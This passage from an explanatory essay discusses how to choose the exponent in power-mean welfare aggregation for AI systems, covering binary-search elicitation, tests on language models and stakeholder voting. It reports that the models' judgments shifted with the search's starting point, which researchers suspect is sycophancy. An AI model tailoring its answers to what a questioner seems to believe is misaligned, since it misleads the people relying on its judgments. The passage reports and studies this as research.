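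A simple case with two equally weighted groups shows the idea. In the first outcome, one group loses 1 and the other loses nothing, which gives a malfare of (1/2)^(1/p). This is 0.5 at p = 1 and approaches 1 as p goes to infinity. In the second outcome, both groups lose c, so malfare is c at every p. The search then runs as follows:

1. Set c to 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, and ask which outcome is better.
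2. If the answer is that both groups should lose 0.75, the exponent is above 2.4. Otherwise it is below 2.4.
3. Move c to the middle of the remaining range and ask again. After the first answer in step 2, for instance, c becomes 0.875, and the next answer shows whether the exponent is above or below 5.2.

Each answer halves the uncertainty about malfare, so 12 answers are enough to estimate it within 0.0001 in this case. Becquey and colleagues measure accuracy by malfare rather than by the exponent because changing the exponent from 1 to 2 changes many decisions, while changing it from 1,000 to 2,000 changes almost none. When there are many equally weighted groups and the exponent is known to lie between q and p, the number of questions needed for an accuracy of ε grows only as log(log(p/q)/ε).

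The method was tested on four language models released in late 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout. The models judged social dilemmas, such as how to distribute disaster relief, in 100 runs with different group weights. The search took at most ten questions on average and never more than 25.

But the answer depended on where the search began. In the disaster-relief dilemma, all four models ended up close to the average objective when the search started at p = 1, but tended to end up more egalitarian when it started at infinity. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with what a user seems to believe, and suggest posing some random dilemmas first.

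Binary search may add to the problem because it discards half of the range after each answer, so one early mistake can put the true exponent out of reach. If someone whose exponent is 10 answers the first question incorrectly in the simple case, every later estimate stays below 2.4. A more robust search would repeat questions or allow for errors, but it would have to ask more questions.

Becquey and colleagues also report that the models differed, with Llama 4 more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 on disaster relief. These differences are hard to interpret because the starting point can move a model from one end of the scale towards the other, and the models may not have a stable exponent.

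The method would work the same way for a regulator, a developer or a member of the public, but the experiments didn't involve people. People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can also depend on wording and order. Since malfare and welfare agree only when they use the average or consider only the worst-off stakeholder, a developer can't infer from an exponent of 3 for losses which p to use for rewards.

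### Leaving the choice to a language model

A language model that distributes resources has to make such tradeoffs whether or not anyone specified p. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models in this role. Each model assigned a series of questions to 12 smaller language models of varying ability, and each assignment counted as a work opportunity. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the assignments, so it would be 1 if every recipient got the same number.

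The models' fairness scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.64, compared with 0.82 for assigning the questions at random. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The models did favour productive recipients, but they seem to have put the value of the output ahead of the recipients' welfare, which is different from maximizing average welfare (p = 1). The recipients' welfare in this test is the number of assignments they get, and the total hardly depends on who gets them. (If anything, giving questions to weak recipients raises the total, because a failed question is assigned again.) A system that maximized the recipients' average welfare would therefore have no reason to concentrate the work.

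Small changes to the instructions shifted this balance. Promising a reward for equal distributions and threatening a penalty for unequal ones each raised fairness by 0.08 on average across the ten models tested. Appealing to evidence raised it by only 0.03, and appealing to fairness as a value by 0.02. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation lowered its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45.

Newer models may be more consistent, but this evidence suggests that asking a model to choose p would give much of the choice to whoever writes the prompt.

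### The people affected

The strongest reason to let affected people choose p is that they bear the consequences. They also know things about their situation that a developer or regulator doesn't, such as whether a reward of 1 is a nuisance or a disaster.

Stakeholders can take part in a project without choosing p. WeBuildAI asked them about a form of inequality, since their reward functions could favour recipients in poorer areas over those closer to the donor. That is a judgment about who should get food, which is separate from how to combine the judgments of 18 stakeholders who disagree. In the later test of learned power means, the researchers decided how to combine them.

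The consensus-statement study by Bakker and colleagues came closer to consulting participants about p, who rated statements selected at three values of it. But the researchers chose those values, and also sampled p from across the range when they selected statements for training the model. Participants rated how much they agreed with each statement but weren't asked which rule they thought fair. Neither project's researchers asked participants to choose p.

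Few people could answer a question about an exponent, but they could compare the results of different exponents. Developers could show them the rewards under X, Y and Z, use a binary search like that of Becquey and colleagues, or let them choose from a portfolio, as Shapira and colleagues suggest for decision-makers.

Someone then has to combine the answers. Averaging them works badly, because a single answer of minus infinity determines the average. The median is less sensitive to extreme answers. As with feature weights, it also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate, as long as each person likes p less the further it moves from their favourite value in either direction.

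But a vote on p can reproduce the problem that a low p was meant to solve. If A, B and C each vote for the value that serves them best, A and B choose p = 1 and C chooses something like −5. The median is 1, and training produces policy X, which leaves C with a reward of 1. Requiring unanimity would protect C, but the three could easily fail to agree.

Organizers could ask people to choose before they know which stakeholder they will be, as in the thought experiments of Rawls and Harsanyi. This is hard to arrange when people already know which language they speak or whether they use a screen reader. Organizers could instead ask people to judge cases that don't affect them, but those people wouldn't have to live with the result.
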